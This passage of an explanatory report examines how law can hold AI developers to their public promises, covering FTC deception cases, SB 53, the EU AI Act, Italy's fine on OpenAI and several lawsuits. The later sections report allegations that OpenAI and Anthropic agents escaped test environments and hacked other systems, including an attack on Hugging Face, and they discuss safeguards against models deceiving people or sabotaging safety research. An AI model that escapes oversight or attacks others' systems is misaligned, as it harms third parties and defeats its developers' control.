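8. When did the researchers stop collecting evidence, and what has the company released or changed since?
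9. What ties do the scorers and their funders have to the companies, and can outsiders check the scores?
10. Which indicators answer the question you actually have? Someone worried about deleted chats should read the answers on deletion and ignore the total.

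## When the law can hold a company to its promise

A company's public promise is usually binding only if a law attaches consequences to it, and each such law protects particular people from a particular wrong. Someone who chose an app because of its privacy promise therefore has a much better case than someone who only read OpenAI's 2015 announcement.

| Route | Who can usually act | What they have to show |
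|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Regulators, state attorneys general, sometimes customers | The company was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them |
| Contract | The other party | An agreement clear enough to enforce, a breach and usually a loss |
| Charitable trust | Attorneys general, sometimes donors | Someone gave money for a particular charitable purpose and the charity used it for another |
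| Settlement with a regulator | The regulator | The company broke a term of the settlement |
| Disclosure statute | The authority that the statute names | The company left out required information or published something false |
| Statements to investors | Investors and securities regulators | A misleading statement about something important to investors; investors who sue often have to prove intent or recklessness, and a loss |

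### Deceptive claims to consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers. The test it set out in a letter to Congress, FTC (1983), has three parts:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If the company is targeting a group such as children, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
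3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

The FTC can act without finding a customer who believed the claim. It presumes that express claims are material, because a business is unlikely to advertise something it thinks customers don't care about. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. Accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. But the FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously.

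"We delete your chats within 30 days" is an express claim about a product, so it could easily meet the test. Google's description of its approach as "bold" and "responsible" is probably puffery. OpenAI's 2015 promise to encourage its researchers to publish fails the test because OpenAI had no product at the time, so the promise could not have affected anyone's choice of one.

#### Everalbum's deleted photos

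Everalbum, a California company, ran Ever, an app that stored people's photos and videos. In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with the company over two alleged deceptions.

The first concerned facial recognition. From July 2018 to April 2019, Everalbum told users that it would not apply the technology to their photos unless they turned it on. But only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union had that choice. The technology was already on for everyone else, and they couldn't turn it off.

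Everalbum also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC, it deleted none of them until at least October 2019.

Both claims meet the test because Everalbum made them expressly and they concerned what would happen to people's family photos. Someone who believed the second claim had no reason to delete each photo by hand before leaving.

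The company had meanwhile taken millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. The settlement therefore required Everalbum to delete three things:

- the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts;
- the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without users' express consent;
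- any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

Without the third requirement, Everalbum could have erased the photos and kept the facial recognition models it had trained on them. A leading AI developer might fear an order to delete its models more than a fine, because a large model costs far more to replace than a photo app's facial recognition.

The FTC later finalized the settlement in a 4–0 vote. No court ruled on the allegations because Everalbum settled, and the announced terms did not include a fine. But a final FTC order has the force of law, and each later violation could have cost the company up to $43,280. To penalize a violation, the FTC would have had to prove only that Everalbum broke the order, not that it deceived anyone.

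#### The FTC and AI since 2025

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. It asked, among other things, how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. The orders collect information and do not accuse anyone of deception, though the answers could lead to a case.

The FTC has also pursued false claims about how well AI products work. In April 2025 it accused the company Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when the detector had scored 53% in a test on general text. Workado settled. Its claim was easy to challenge because it contained a number, whereas a promise to "respect your privacy" is much harder to disprove.

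### Contracts and donations

A privacy promise in a product's terms can form part of a contract with the customer, but so can any exceptions to that promise. OpenAI promised to delete chats unless it had legal reasons to keep them, so a customer would have struggled to sue the company for keeping chats under a court order.

Founding promises are harder to enforce because few people can show that the company owed them anything. Elon Musk had a better claim than most because he co-founded OpenAI and donated to it. He argued that its leaders had accepted his money for a charitable project and then turned the project into a business for private gain.

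In May 2026 the court dismissed Musk's claims in *Musk v. OpenAI* because he had filed them too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise, so the case is not proof either way.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for broad promises. The period for suing usually starts when the claimant learns, or should have learned, of the breach, but a company can retreat from openness over many years. OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 in 2019 and withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, and people could reasonably disagree about which step, if either, broke a promise. Someone who waits for an unmistakable breach may be too late to sue.

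Even if Musk had sued OpenAI earlier, he would have found it hard to argue that he gave money because it had promised to publish everything. He had agreed by email in 2016 that OpenAI did not need to share its science.

#### OpenAI's agreement with California

State attorneys general supervise charities, so they can sometimes obtain terms that a donor could not. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in October 2025, when it restructured its business. Under the memorandum:

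- the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security;
- the non-profit's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model;
- the committee's chair sits on the non-profit's board but not the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings.

These terms are far more specific than the 2015 announcement. Anyone can check the chair's position by comparing the two lists of directors. Bonta's office could ask for minutes to find out whether the committee has ever delayed a release. The rule about directors' reasons is the hardest to check, because directors thinking about profit could still describe their decision in terms of the mission.

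### Statements to investors

A company that sells shares can also be liable for misleading the people who buy them. In the United States, investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, that the statement was important, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. But buyers can sue the company without proving intent if an important false statement appears in the document it files before selling shares to the public.

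Regulators can act without waiting for investors to lose money. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Delphia, an investment adviser, $225,000 for claiming that it used clients' data to improve its AI's investment predictions, when it had not built that ability.

This route protects investors' money, so it covers openness and privacy only where they affect a company's value. Investors could have a strong case if a developer falsely told them that it had permission to train on its customers' data, because the company might have to pay damages or destroy a model. If a company published fewer papers than it had promised, few investors would lose money and some might gain.

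### Italy's fine on OpenAI

European data protection law imposes duties on companies whether or not they promise anything. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported in December 2024 that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had fined OpenAI €15 million.

The Garante found that OpenAI had:

- not notified it of a data breach in March 2023;
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it started;
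- given people inadequate information about its use of their data;
- not set up a way to check users' ages;
- not run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 a Rome court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the decision because the Garante had no authority to make it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main or only European establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so each country's authority could act. The Garante began formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, and on 15 February Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European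 establishment.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The judge disagreed and held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland, because it had not yet reached a final decision. Other European authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI there, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, so an assessor should record the fine as annulled for lack of jurisdiction and the alleged violations as undecided. Ireland's regulator could still take them up. PPC Land reports that Canadian regulators, considering a similar question, found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset.

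### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and made safety frameworks legally binding on the largest developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its strictest rules to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must:

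- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

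A developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, but it can still rewrite the framework. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. The statute required Anthropic to publish the change and a justification, but not to keep the commitment.

SB 53 also sets a clearer deadline for system cards than the White House commitments did. Google had postponed its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental". Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for use, whatever it calls the release. The law makes an exception for releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but that exception would be hard to apply to a release open to anyone with a Google account.

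#### False statements

Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. The largest developers also must not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still break the law.

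The ban is narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack by a model that nobody is supervising. A challenge to a false claim about deleting chats or publishing research would normally have to rely on consumer protection law.

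The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the strictest rules, though several violations could add up. According to the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption, and replaced public reports on the risks of models used inside companies with confidential summaries for the state.

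SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not extend this protection to reports made to outside evaluators, so an employee who told METR about a danger could not rely on it, even if METR was investigating at the company's request.

### What the European Union requires

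The EU's AI Act covers some subjects that SB 53 leaves out. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models are among the most powerful. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents.

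Of these documents, only the summary of training content has to be public. The Act may therefore give regulators a good deal of evidence that other outsiders never see.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a company must make its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline makes this commitment much easier to check than Anthropic's White House promise to share information about risks, which had no deadline.

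Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The European Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

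### The first tests

#### An ambiguous safety framework

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It was the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards for such a model, in case it deceived people or sabotaged safety research, and found no sign that OpenAI had added them.

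OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work alone for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model could not. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, thought the original wording was clear.

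The good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance. But it covers only statements, so a court could still decide that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He wants the court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its practices, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026).

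The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws. One bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the other deals with public nuisances. Bonta alleges that:

- OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped;
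- it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later;
- it failed to follow its own internal policies;
- it has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, by its own admission to his office;
- it refused to give investigators detailed information about all of these incidents.

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has identified. He also said OpenAI took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. Other developers' failures might show that the problem is hard to solve, but they wouldn't make a misleading assurance true.

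The attack alone doesn't prove that OpenAI misled anyone, since a company can describe its safeguards honestly and they can still fail. Bonta would have a stronger case if he could match specific public assurances with internal records showing that they were false or incomplete when OpenAI made them. The nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, not on a promise, so he could win it even if he lost on the assurances.

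SB 53 is not among the laws cited on the complaint's first page. It may have been a poor fit, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident under that law mainly when someone is hurt or killed.

#### Florida's lawsuit

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the state alleged they hid serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings.

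The FTC's test would probably give different results for two of the statements that Florida attacks, as quoted by PPC Land, although Florida is suing in its own right. OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" is close to puffery. But OpenAI also told parents in LinkedIn advertisements that "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT. Parents might well rely on that claim, and a court could examine whether the protections existed and were always on.

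Some of Florida's evidence is less relevant to that claim. The state cites a study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers about world events. The study may count against claims that ChatGPT is reliable, but it doesn't show that the protections for teenagers were missing.

#### Planned investigations in Europe

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. A planned investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to use its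 new powers to respond to some of the most serious incidents so far.

### Does liability make companies promise less?

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise, its lawyers may advise it to promise less or to choose vaguer words. Deception law encourages this, because a company can't lie about deletion if it never mentions it. Candour can also create legal risk. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents against the company, and other companies may now hesitate to count theirs.

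Some evidence supports this concern. OpenAI defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by pointing to the ambiguity of its own framework, which gives other companies a reason to leave theirs unclear. But companies were hedging before they faced these penalties. xAI replaced firm commitments with "may" in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53. It may have expected the law, but it may equally have wanted more freedom regardless.

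Supporters of mandatory disclosure reply that it stops companies from staying silent. A large developer in California must publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments even if its lawyers would prefer not to. If it removes something to protect trade secrets or security, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

This reply is convincing for facts, such as whether a company tested a model and what it found, but weaker for promises about future conduct. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that the law basically asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company could comply with a plan so loose that the company would never have to stop anything.

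Fewer promises might not be a great loss, because the public loses little when a company withdraws a vague statement that nobody could check. Losing a specific commitment is more serious, even an imperfect one such as Anthropic's old promise to pause. Lawmakers can make that less likely by punishing false statements and secret breaches while letting companies change their rules openly, as SB 53 largely does.

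Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a company to publish the science behind its models or release their weights. A company that fears liability on those subjects can still choose not to make promises about them.
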